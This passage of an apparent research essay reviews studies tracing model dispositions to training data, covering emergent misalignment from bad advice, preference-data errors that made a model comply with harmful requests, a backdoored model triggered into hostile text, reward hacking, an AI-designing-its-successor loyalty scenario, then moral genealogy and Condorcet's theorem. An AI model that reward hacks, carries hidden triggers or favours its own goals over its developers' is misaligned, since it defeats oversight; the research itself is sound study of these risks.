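Because the researchers removed the groups cumulatively, the results are evidence about the whole ranking and don't give a leave-group-out effect for conspiracy theories or any other single concept. The groups are also broad, since the top fifth of the features under Concept Influence covered 70% of the training examples. Where groups overlap, their separate effects generally won't add up to the total even if the examples don't interact, because an example that activates both a slavery feature and a crime feature counts in both groups.

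### Preference data and fitted policies

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) adapted the approach to preference data and tested it on the pairs that OLMo 2's developers used. For a prompt on which preference training changed the model's response, the method subtracts the activations on the old response from those on the new one. For each training pair, it subtracts the activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one. A pair scores high when its difference points in the same direction as the difference for the prompt.

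After preference training, the model complied with 7.63% of harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, though it almost always refused the same requests without one. Most of the highest-scoring preference pairs were data errors in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeating the preference training reduced harmful compliance to 2.86%. Removing random sets of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so ordinary variation can hardly explain so large a drop. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.66%. Swapping the responses in 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful compliance, to 4.96%, so part of the improvement from swapping doesn't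 depend on finding the right pairs. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, a gradient-based method and a language model that rated toxicity both did better than the activation method.

A disposition can also depend on several concepts at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first describe a model's tendency to refuse requests with a regression on 75 sparse autoencoder features. If $X$ holds the features' activations on a set of prompts and $Y$ holds the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", the coefficients are

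$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the coefficients small. They then simulate one training step on a single example and calculate how $W$ would change. The example can alter how the model represents the prompts, which changes $X$, or how readily it refuses them, which changes $Y$.

Attributing a disposition to concepts can reveal side effects that a single direction would not show. One training example taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as expected, but also the link between refusal and a feature for generalisations about religious and ethnic groups. It weakened the link between refusal and a feature for copyright permissions. An example that teaches a model to condemn snooping could similarly make the model harsher about other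 things partners do.

However, the regression describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues also used the scores to help human reviewers remove unsuitable examples from a set of 200. After retraining on the remaining examples, accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% for the full set. They acknowledge that they ran only one seed and did not compare this with removing the same number of random examples. Refusal also differs from a verdict, because a model may refuse to discuss an act without judging it and may condemn an act while discussing it freely.

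### From misaligned personas to web documents

The studies so far trace behaviour to fine-tuning data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for sources in the kind of text used in pretraining. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned other copies on sound advice in the same fields. They then compared the two versions on 44 prompts to find which features the harmful advice had amplified. The most amplified features included those for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to strip a model of its safety rules.

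The researchers picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading their descriptions, then steered with each one to see whether it could produce misalignment by itself. About a fifth could. Steering with the strongest, a feature for evil or uncensored personas in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. One feature of the smaller Gemma 2 responded to moralising about gender and sexuality, and steering with it produced misaligned answers 35% of the time. It is the closest of these features to moral judgment, but the test measured harmful answers to open questions, not verdicts on particular acts.

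Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents, spread equally over 24 topics, by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top 1,000 documents for some features were largely about fictional villains, domination or abuse. The top documents for features for sarcasm and for getting around restrictions were much more varied, and shared a tone or an attitude more than a subject. For some of these features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top 1,000, while a random selection would have about 4% from each topic.

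These results suggest how a disposition could have sources scattered across a corpus that dividing it by publisher or topic would never bring together. They don't show that the influence is diffuse. A few documents could have most of the effect even if the sources cover many topics, and average activation was 3 to 15 times higher at rank 1,000 than at rank 30,000.

To check the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned the relevant model on each feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight of them the increase was among the model's 200 largest. This shows that the documents tend to push the model in the predicted direction. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against random web text, but the researchers used their random-document control to measure misalignment rates, not these shifts.

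The researchers next tested whether the documents could cause misalignment, and found that human-written text did not do so reliably. For three of the features, they filtered the top 50,000 documents down to 1,000, cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable question. The highest misalignment rate after training on these pairs was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Gentler training on 500 pairs kept that model coherent, but only 0.83% of its answers were misaligned.

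Synthetic question-and-answer pairs had more effect. Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent, after training on pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same kind of documents as inspiration. The effect also carried over between models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.83% after training on pairs derived from Gemma 3's feature.

The random-document control helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of the format. The table gives misalignment rates for Gemma 3 after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

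| Source documents | Human-written text | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen at random | 1.67% | 3.96% |
| Chosen by the feature | 4.58% | 10.42% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content contributes the larger share of the misalignment from synthetic pairs. But the effect of choosing documents by the feature is 6.46 percentage points with synthetic pairs and 2.91 with human-written text. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is 3.55 points (10.42 − 3.96 − 4.58 + 1.67), so content and format seem to be complementary, and how much the content contributes depends on the format.

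These figures are rough, partly because about a third of the answers in the human-written column were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times higher when the synthetic pairs came from documents chosen using the feature. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant on its own, and each condition tested only one fine-tuned model on eight questions.

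Vetter and colleagues acknowledge two limits on their attribution. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the million documents are a proxy, and nobody knows whether any of the models were trained on them. The link between documents and features is also only correlational, since a document may activate a villain feature because the model had already learned about villains elsewhere. Finding out where the feature came from would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford.

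### Do moral concepts have usable directions?

Concept attribution could apply to moral dispositions only if models represent moral concepts in a suitable form. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the models' activations that correspond to moral foundations theory, which divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They examined 14 models, half of them without post-training. For each foundation, they averaged the activations over about 200 short scenarios and compared the result with the average for scenarios from the other foundations or for breaches of social convention.

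They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, posts about a given foundation lay further along its direction than breaches of convention did, so the distinctions seem to arise in pretraining. The separation varied a lot. They report their accuracy measure only as above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the weakest directions may barely beat guessing.

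Steering had clearer effects. Yu and colleagues steered the models along each direction and measured their answers to a standard questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers shifted steadily as the steering grew stronger. In four models, they also steered with the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction, and in 17 of 20 cases the effect was larger than with the direction itself. Some of these features were more specific than the foundations. In one model, the care foundation had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

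Moral concepts therefore have directions that affect moral answers, as Concept Influence requires. But these directions distinguish kinds of moral concern, and a verdict depends on whether the answer condemns or defends the act. A post condemning a husband for reading his wife's messages and a post defending him may both be about care or loyalty, so both could lie far along the same direction. Documents that strengthen that direction might make the model more sensitive to the moral issue without making it more likely to condemn him.

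A researcher could find a better direction for this purpose by contrasting answers that condemn an act with similarly worded answers that excuse it, across many acts. The researcher could then check whether steering along that direction changes the model's verdicts on new cases before using it to score documents. Yu and colleagues did not trace their directions to training data, and no published study appears to have done so for a direction of this kind.

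### The choice of concept

Researchers partly decide what kind of source an attribution can find when they choose the concept. Any direction has a top 1,000 documents, and the same model and corpus can produce very different rankings. A researcher who builds a direction for sin will probably find sermons near the top, while one who builds a direction for consent will probably find advice columns.

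The name of a direction can also overstate what it measures. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses seven persona vectors and warns that they are "operational readouts rather than independent psychological assessments". The reverse of its sycophancy direction should identify advice that pushes back against the user, but it scored only 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing advice in which pushback was central from advice with none.

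Random baselines partly address the objection. In each of three models, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of amplified features. On average, the highest misalignment rate a random feature could produce without making the model incoherent was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen features. Their choice of concepts was therefore not arbitrary. But a random feature is a weak baseline, since most of the pool concerned things like prompt structure. To show that consent matters more than sin, a researcher would have to compare those two directions directly.

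Another reply is to draw the concept from the data. Xiao and Aranguri found the formatting loophole by clustering the similarities between training pairs and changes in behaviour on ordinary user prompts, without specifying what to look for. They also found from the same clusters that the model had learned to put headings in bold and give longer answers to greetings. Kowal and colleagues trained a tiny model to produce hostile text after a hidden trigger. They found the relevant features by comparing the model's features before and after that training, with no information about the trigger, and could then identify the responsible examples with high accuracy. People still had to decide which of Xiao and Aranguri's clusters deserved attention, so this approach reduces the investigator's influence but doesn't remove it.

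Retraining is the most demanding check, because the researcher can measure the outcome without using the direction. In the snooping example, the researcher could train one model without the 10,000 documents that score highest for sin, another without the 10,000 that score highest for consent, and a third without 10,000 random ones. If the probability of condemnation fell from 0.90 to 0.60 only in the model trained without the consent documents, the researcher's preference for one concept over another could not have produced that result.

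Even then, the experiment would show that those documents matter, but not that the concept is the reason. A sermon against spying on one's spouse could activate both the sin direction and the consent direction, so the critic would also need to remove documents that activate only one of them. If almost every document that activates the sin direction also activates the consent direction, the critic can't distinguish the two explanations by removing whole documents.

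## What happens when groups of data are removed, kept or added

An attribution score predicts how a model's behaviour would change if its training data were different, and retraining on different data tests that prediction. A researcher can rank the training examples by score, train one model without the highest-ranked examples and another without the lowest-ranked, and compare how the two behave. If they don't differ in the predicted direction, the scores are wrong, even if the highest-ranked examples look plausible.

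Removing a group of documents from the training data shows whether the behaviour depends on that group when all the other data is present. Training on the group alone shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Adding new documents of the same kind to the complete corpus shows the effect of more such text, which may differ from the effect of similar text already there.

Removing a group of data can't by itself show that the group is redundant, because removing text with no influence would also change little. In the redundant version of the snooping example, the model still condemns snooping when trained without the forums and fiction (group A), and also when trained with them but without the religious writing and philosophy (group B). Together, these results show that B can replace A. Adding more advice columns to the full corpus might change nothing because the probability is already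 high, even though the existing columns help explain why it is high.

To test the effect of one group "alone" in pretraining, a researcher has to keep all the unrelated text and leave out only the other groups that might affect the model's verdict. A model trained only on advice forums might be unable to answer a moral question. Fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because they start from a model that can already answer questions.

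### Removing and keeping bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment by removing or keeping groups of examples. They used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that had completed supervised fine-tuning. After training it on one dataset, they asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whether to go scuba diving without training, and collected ten answers to each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

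To score the training examples, the researchers contrasted misaligned answers with aligned answers to the same question. Without this contrast, an example could score highly just for teaching the model to give advice or write English. They used both an influence function and a simpler comparison of gradient directions, which gave similar results. They trained 12 models for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three data orders, to average out chance differences between runs.

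More than 95% of the original model's answers were rated as aligned. The table gives approximate results after training on bad career advice.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| Without a random 20% | 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Only a random 5% | slightly above 45% |

The choice of examples mattered even more when the researchers kept only a little of the data. Training on a selected 5% gave misalignment rates as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on the selection. They also sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained on each one. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. Between these two groups, the rate mostly fell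 as influence fell, so the scores distinguished examples across the whole ranking and not only at its ends.

An example's influence depended on more than how harmful it looked. The researchers also ranked the career advice with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, more accurately than influence scores did. Yet removing the top fifth by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the top fifth by harmfulness.

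It remains unclear what makes an example influential. One of the highest-scoring answers told a jobseeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scoring recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but choosing examples by these properties changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

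Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten other Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every one, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples only partly overlapped between models. Influence rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the other two datasets. Filtering Olmo's training data with another model's scores was generally less effective than using Olmo's own. If the same is true of moral verdicts, an account of where one model's verdict came from may not hold for another model trained on the same text.

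### Redundancy in the bad advice

A random 5% of the bad-advice examples, or 295 of them, produced as much misalignment as the full set, so the examples are highly redundant. If all the examples contributed equally and their effects added up, that subset would have produced only about a twentieth of the misalignment, roughly 2 percentage points. The researchers could have split the data into 20 random groups, any one of which would have been enough to produce the full effect. Someone who removed one group and saw no change might wrongly conclude that its examples had no influence.

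A single pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) caused little misalignment. But when the researchers repeated the examples to give the model as many updates as with the full dataset, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

The least influential examples also had opposite effects depending on what other data the model was trained on. Removing them from the full dataset increased misalignment, so they must have been reducing it, but training on them alone still produced a model far more misaligned than the original. A fixed contribution per example could not explain both results, because it would have to lower misalignment in the first case and raise it in the second.

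One possible explanation is that the misalignment rate is roughly the average severity of the examples the model trains on. Mild examples would then raise the rate of an aligned model but lower the rate of a model otherwise trained only on severe ones, and a random subset would give the same rate as the full dataset. If removing the top fifth lowers the average from 45% to 40%, that fifth must average 65%, since 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 40 = 45. By the same reasoning, the bottom fifth must average about 5%.

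The first prediction is close to the rate of roughly 65% for the most influential tenth. The second is too low, because even the least influential tenth gave a rate of around 25%. Averaging therefore explains part of the pattern, but mild examples alone produce more misalignment than it predicts. This is only a rough check using approximate figures, and Paulo and colleagues did not test an averaging model.

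The researchers acknowledge that their method can't reveal interactions between particular types of example. Comparing random subsets shows that the examples can replace one another in general, but not which kinds can replace which. To find out whether advice to lie and advice to avoid training courses are interchangeable, for example, a researcher would have to train models on each kind alone, on both, and on neither.

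### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI systems from the start of training becomes more likely to behave like them. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model read an ordinary web corpus, and another read the same corpus with most discussion of AI replaced by other text. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

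The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt described it as an AI.

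| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Documents about aligned AI lowered the rate by 36 percentage points before post-training. The reduction shrank to about 29 points after post-training and persisted after further fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions.

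Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action by 6 points before post-training, but after post-training its rate was 14 points below the ordinary model's. The researchers suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action about 47% of the time after post-training. The effect of a group of documents can therefore depend on when they appear in training and what training follows.

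The researchers also removed the discussion of AI and added the synthetic documents about aligned AI to the same corpus, which gave a misaligned choice rate of 4%. This completes a comparison of four training runs like the one for groups A and B. Removing the discussion of AI lowered the odds of a misaligned choice by 45% without the synthetic documents and by 57% with them. The two changes look redundant only in percentage points, because the removal lowered the rate by 14 points without the synthetic documents and by 5 points with them. With one training run per condition, chance could account for the difference in the odds reductions.

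The researchers asked every question in eight ways, with the answers in both orders, to reduce the effects of wording and of a preference for the first option. The held-out scenarios show that the model did not merely memorise answers. However, the same language model generated both sets of scenarios from texts about AI safety, so they have a similar style and cover similar risks.

The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match the test. For each covered scenario, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the aligned action. The results show that targeted text can change a disposition, but natural text is rarely so focused. Fiction about virtuous AI characters worked much less well. The researchers suggest that stories may be less effective because much of their text describes plot and setting. Much of a corpus's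 text about trust and privacy is also in stories, so it may have less influence than we would expect from its volume.

The filtered corpus provides better evidence about natural text, but the filter removed neutral discussion of machine learning as well as stories about dangerous robots. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore can't be attributed to those stories alone.

The effect was also fairly narrow. Adding documents about aligned AI made little difference to standard measures of personality such as agreeableness, and it didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models in the table became misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

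### Adding documents about a moral value

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes but contained no instructions to care about animals. This model scored 77% on a test of 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers.

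The model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the one trained on question-and-answer pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that documents work better. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. The test measures whether an answer considers things like animal suffering, and an answer can do that without judging the practice to be wrong.

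The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect survived post-training on more than two million examples, possibly because those models were trained on about a thousand times as much synthetic text. Because later training can remove the effect, measuring a verdict right after adding documents could greatly overstate their influence on the finished model.

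Training documents can also change what a model says it believes without changing how it behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a scoring system instead of doing its task properly. Training on synthetic documents led a model to say that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, even under adversarial questioning. The researchers hoped this would stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack, but it did not. Similarly, adding essays against snooping might lead a model to condemn it when asked but still help a user read a partner's messages.

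### Grouping by task and by topic

The groups of training data considered so far were mostly based on the text's source or topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a text's topic with those of its task, meaning what the writer is asked to do. They created harmful training data on three topics (medicine, finance and sport) for each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12.

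Misalignment spread more easily between topics than between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance, but was less likely to write harmful summaries. The exception was advice and tutoring, which strongly affected each other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. If the same is true of moral verdicts, advice columns about money and work could affect the verdict on snooping more than news reports about privacy do. A researcher could test this by removing all the advice from one corpus and an equal amount of text about privacy from another.

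Askin and colleagues also found that the effect of fine-tuning can depend on the pretraining data. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which each problem had two valid answers, and labelled one of them misaligned. They varied the share of pretraining examples that gave the misaligned answer, from about a third to all of them. On the hardest task, this increase roughly doubled how far misalignment spread to other topics after identical fine-tuning, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference.

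Distillation experiments show that a text's influence can be unrelated to its content. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token. When a student learned from a deliberately misaligned teacher's probabilities on correct solutions to mathematics problems, its misalignment rate rose from about 7% to about 22%. The student's training text contained no harmful documents, so searching it would not reveal the source of the misalignment. Distillation is common in post-training, and a model could acquire a moral verdict from its teacher in the same way.

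### How much misalignment rates depend on the test

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of misalignment make stronger claims than their evidence supports. Studies of emergent misalignment often use about 50 questions and sometimes fewer than 10, and many tell the judging model that the answers might be harmful, which could bias its ratings. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

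Fine-tuning a model on harmless but unusual data also led to some misalignment, at a rate of 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for scatological text. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content in particular caused the misalignment.

These criticisms apply less to Paulo and colleagues' results. Their rates were mostly far higher, and they used the same judge for every condition, so a lenient or harsh judge would affect all of them. Removing the suggestion of harm from the judge's instructions also barely changed the scores. But averaging over 12 runs can't make up for having only 44 questions. The models gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety, many of which ask for advice, as the training examples do. Some of the apparently broad misalignment may therefore be the habit of giving bad advice, applied to a new topic. Vetter and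 colleagues' highest rates, of around 10%, are more sensitive to the choice of judge, although their comparison with randomly chosen documents partly guards against this.

*Alignment Pretraining* avoids the problem of unreliable judges by having its models choose between two fixed actions. This format is closer to asking whether an act is right or wrong, but it shows only which action a model selects in a multiple-choice test.

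Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence about a model's behaviour, evidence about the effects of that behaviour, and evidence about its causes. Retraining on different data can show that the data caused a change, but not that the change happened because the model acquired an "evil persona" or a commitment to privacy. Supporting that kind of claim would require experiments on the model's internal states.

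### What would have to hold for moral verdicts

To apply these findings to moral verdicts, researchers would first have to show that verdicts change along with misalignment. In one of the 44 questions, a man whose girlfriend left him and blocked his calls asks how to make her talk to him. A misaligned model might help him harass her, yet still condemn harassment if asked about it directly. Researchers could check this with little extra work by asking each retrained model for verdicts on a set of acts, including snooping, and comparing the changes in verdicts with the changes in the misalignment rate.

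The sources of a verdict would also have to be redundant in the way that the bad-advice examples are. Those examples all had the same format and purpose, so any random sample resembled the whole dataset. A random fifth of a web corpus would probably resemble the rest too, and removing it would probably not change the verdict on snooping. But religious writing is not a random sample, so the bad-advice experiments can't show whether forums and novels would produce the same verdict without it.

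Misalignment may also be easier to add or remove than an ordinary verdict, because it is a departure from how the model behaved before. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on harmless data for almost any task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. They suggest that similar results in their distillation experiments may reflect the models' extensive earlier safety training. Condemning a partner who snoops is probably ordinary behaviour for a model, which both pretraining and post-training support. If so, its sources may be even more redundant than those of misalignment, and removing any one of them may have less effect.

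A direct test would require pretraining models with group A, with group B, with both and with neither. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 each, so five runs of each of the four versions would cost about $700,000. But models of this size may be too small to judge everyday acts reliably. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments was too small to do so when asked directly. Researchers would therefore first have to confirm that a model trained on the full corpus judges snooping consistently, either immediately after pretraining or after the same post-training that the other versions would receive.

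## Whether agreement among many sources can vindicate a verdict

Suppose researchers ran those experiments and traced the verdict on snooping to a million documents, each with a negligible share of the influence. A defender of the verdict might offer this result as a vindicating genealogy, arguing that one sermon or advice column can easily be mistaken but a million writers are unlikely to make the same mistake.

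Vindication could take two forms. A truth-tracking vindication shows that a belief came from a process that responds to what is true. A practical vindication shows that a way of thinking or acting meets a need that people endorse.

### Responding to moral truth

The philosopher Gilbert Harman denied that moral facts help explain anyone's moral beliefs. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) sets out his example of someone who sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks that it is wrong. The observer already believes that cruelty to animals is wrong, which is enough to explain the thought. But when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed through, the best explanation includes a real proton. If Harman was right, no history of the verdict on snooping could show that it responded to moral truth, however many sources the verdict had.

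Nicholas Sturgeon replied by asking what the observer would have thought if the act had not been wrong. He thinks the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If it had not been wrong, the hoodlums would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, and the observer would not have condemned them. The belief therefore depends on the moral fact. A critic can answer that the cruelty alone explains the belief. Sturgeon thinks the cruelty and the wrongness are inseparable, as water and H₂O are, and that people discover this by experience. As the Pomona notes point out, he then has to explain how.

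According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Sturgeon thought it would be enough for his argument if moral facts helped to explain any moral belief at all, not just moral observations. For example, he claimed that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America, and that this helps to explain why widespread opposition arose when and where it did. That explanation doesn't have to depend on any single pamphlet or speech. A truth-tracking vindication therefore doesn't require an identifiable source, as long as the process that produced the belief would have led to a different one if the moral facts had been different.

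Researchers can partly test this on a model. If the probability of condemnation falls from 0.90 to 0.05 when the story says the partner gave permission, the verdict responds to permission. But it responds to moral truth only if the lack of permission is what makes the reading wrong. A model trained on the writings of a society that forbids marriage between religions might condemn interfaith couples and approve of others, and it would pass the same kind of test. Sturgeon concedes that a false moral theory leads people to false observations, but adds that false scientific theories do too.

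A defender could instead argue that the process is generally reliable. This argument also requires identifying only a kind of process, but how reliable the process is depends on how broadly the defender describes the questions it answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people may judge well across a wide range of tasks and badly on a narrow one, such as trials in which lying witnesses seem honest. Similarly, training on human writing might give reliable verdicts on theft and unreliable ones on newer questions about privacy. The defender therefore needs the process's track record on questions like the one at issue, and compiling that record requires knowing the right answers.

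Some philosophers ask for more than reliability. *Vindicating Reasons* (Longworth, 2021) compares Bernard Williams's and David Wiggins's standards for vindication. For Williams, a change of outlook is vindicated if people on both sides of it have reason to see it as an improvement. He thought liberalism had prevailed over the old monarchies without winning an argument in this sense, because the two sides shared no aim that liberal ideas served better. For Wiggins, a vindicating explanation shows that a belief arose because it was the only one that could survive reflection. By either standard, counting the documents that agree is not enough, because the count leaves out their writers' reasons.

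Longworth argues that even universal agreement would not show that a belief is true, since people may be unable to doubt something false. He also argues that a belief is not discredited just because its history fails to vindicate it, since some good reasons for a belief may be available only to people who already hold it. So if the appeal to a million writers fails, that does not count against the verdict on snooping.

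### Meeting a need

Practical genealogies don't require an identifiable source either. Edward Craig's account of the concept of knowledge starts from people's need for information and then describes how the concept could become more objective, or less tied to any one person's needs. Nobody in this account invents the concept, and Craig wrote that prehistory was "no essential part of my argument". Queloz reads Craig's account, like Williams's account of truthfulness, as a model that applies to the present as much as to the past.

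A similar story about snooping might begin with people's need to confide in friends, which requires that their messages stay private. If nearly everyone has this need, it should leave traces in forums, novels and sermons alike, so we would expect a diffuse origin. But the need itself supports the practice, and the million documents are at most evidence that the need is widespread.

The conditions that made a practice useful must also still hold. Queloz discusses Nicholas Smyth's use of this requirement against several genealogies of morality. Philip Kitcher's genealogy, for example, explains morality by the benefits of cooperation in groups of 50 to 150 people who expect to meet again, but modern societies are not like that. Queloz replies that the conditions may persist in parts of society, such as families. Couples and their friends still need to be able to confide in each other, so the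 story about snooping may meet the requirement. The relevant need belongs to the people who ask the model for advice, and the model doesn't have to share it.

In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Queloz also considers needs that arise only in particular societies. A norm that developed among people with private rooms and sealed letters might be less suited to a household that shares one phone. A practical vindication is also a poor guide to individual cases, since it could justify a general habit of condemning snooping without settling whether someone who fears violence may read a partner's messages. *How Far Can Genealogies Affect the Space of Reasons?* argues that these genealogies are ambiguous about what they give reasons for.

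For some practices the actual history matters more, because their authority depends on a claim about how they arose. Queloz's examples include democratic decisions and the Catholic doctrine that clergy inherit their authority from the Apostles through an unbroken line. A developer who asked people to trust a model because it distils humanity's moral judgment would be making such a claim. Evidence that training doesn't distil that judgment would then undermine the model's authority.

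### Condorcet's theorem

The best argument that many judgments are better than one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose $n$ people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is greater than one half, and whether one person is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

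$$P_n = \sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

By Condorcet's theorem, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1, because chance errors increasingly cancel and the share of correct votes settles near $p$, which is above one half.

The majority verdict of a large group is reliable even when each judge is only slightly better than chance. If each judge is right 52% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 66% of the time, in a group of 1,001 about 90%, and in a group of 10,000 more than 99.99%.

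The voters don't all have to be equally competent. Hawthorne defends versions of the theorem in which their average competence need only be a little above chance, provided each voter follows their own judgment and not a faction's. This matters for a web corpus, whose writers vary widely in competence. Adding less competent voters can still make the majority less reliable, so more text isn't always better.

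The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. A defender can accept this without believing in objective moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a society could construct its own moral standards, as long as it did so before the vote. But if "wrong" meant "condemned by most of the corpus", the majority could never be mistaken, and its agreement would not be evidence of anything else.

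### How many independent sources a million documents are worth

Writers can be statistically dependent even if they have never read one another. They may rely on the same evidence, share concepts and a language, or work under the same conditions. English-speaking writers, for example, share the word "snooping", which already implies disapproval. If something they share misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others too.

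In the 1990s Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes, and some of his results show majorities improving as the votes become more independent. A short calculation shows how much correlation matters. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that its variance is $p(1-p)$. If every pair of votes has correlation $r$, the share of correct votes $\bar R$ has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

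Independent votes would have a variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. The correlated votes are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{ind}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. This number differs from the effective number of documents, which measures how unevenly documents share their influence. A million documents with equal influence can still be worth very few independent judgments.

With a million documents and a correlation of $r = 0.01$, $n_{\text{ind}}$ is about 100. It cannot exceed $1/r$, so a billion more documents of the same kind would barely increase it. The table shows the result for a million documents whose writers are each right 52% of the time.

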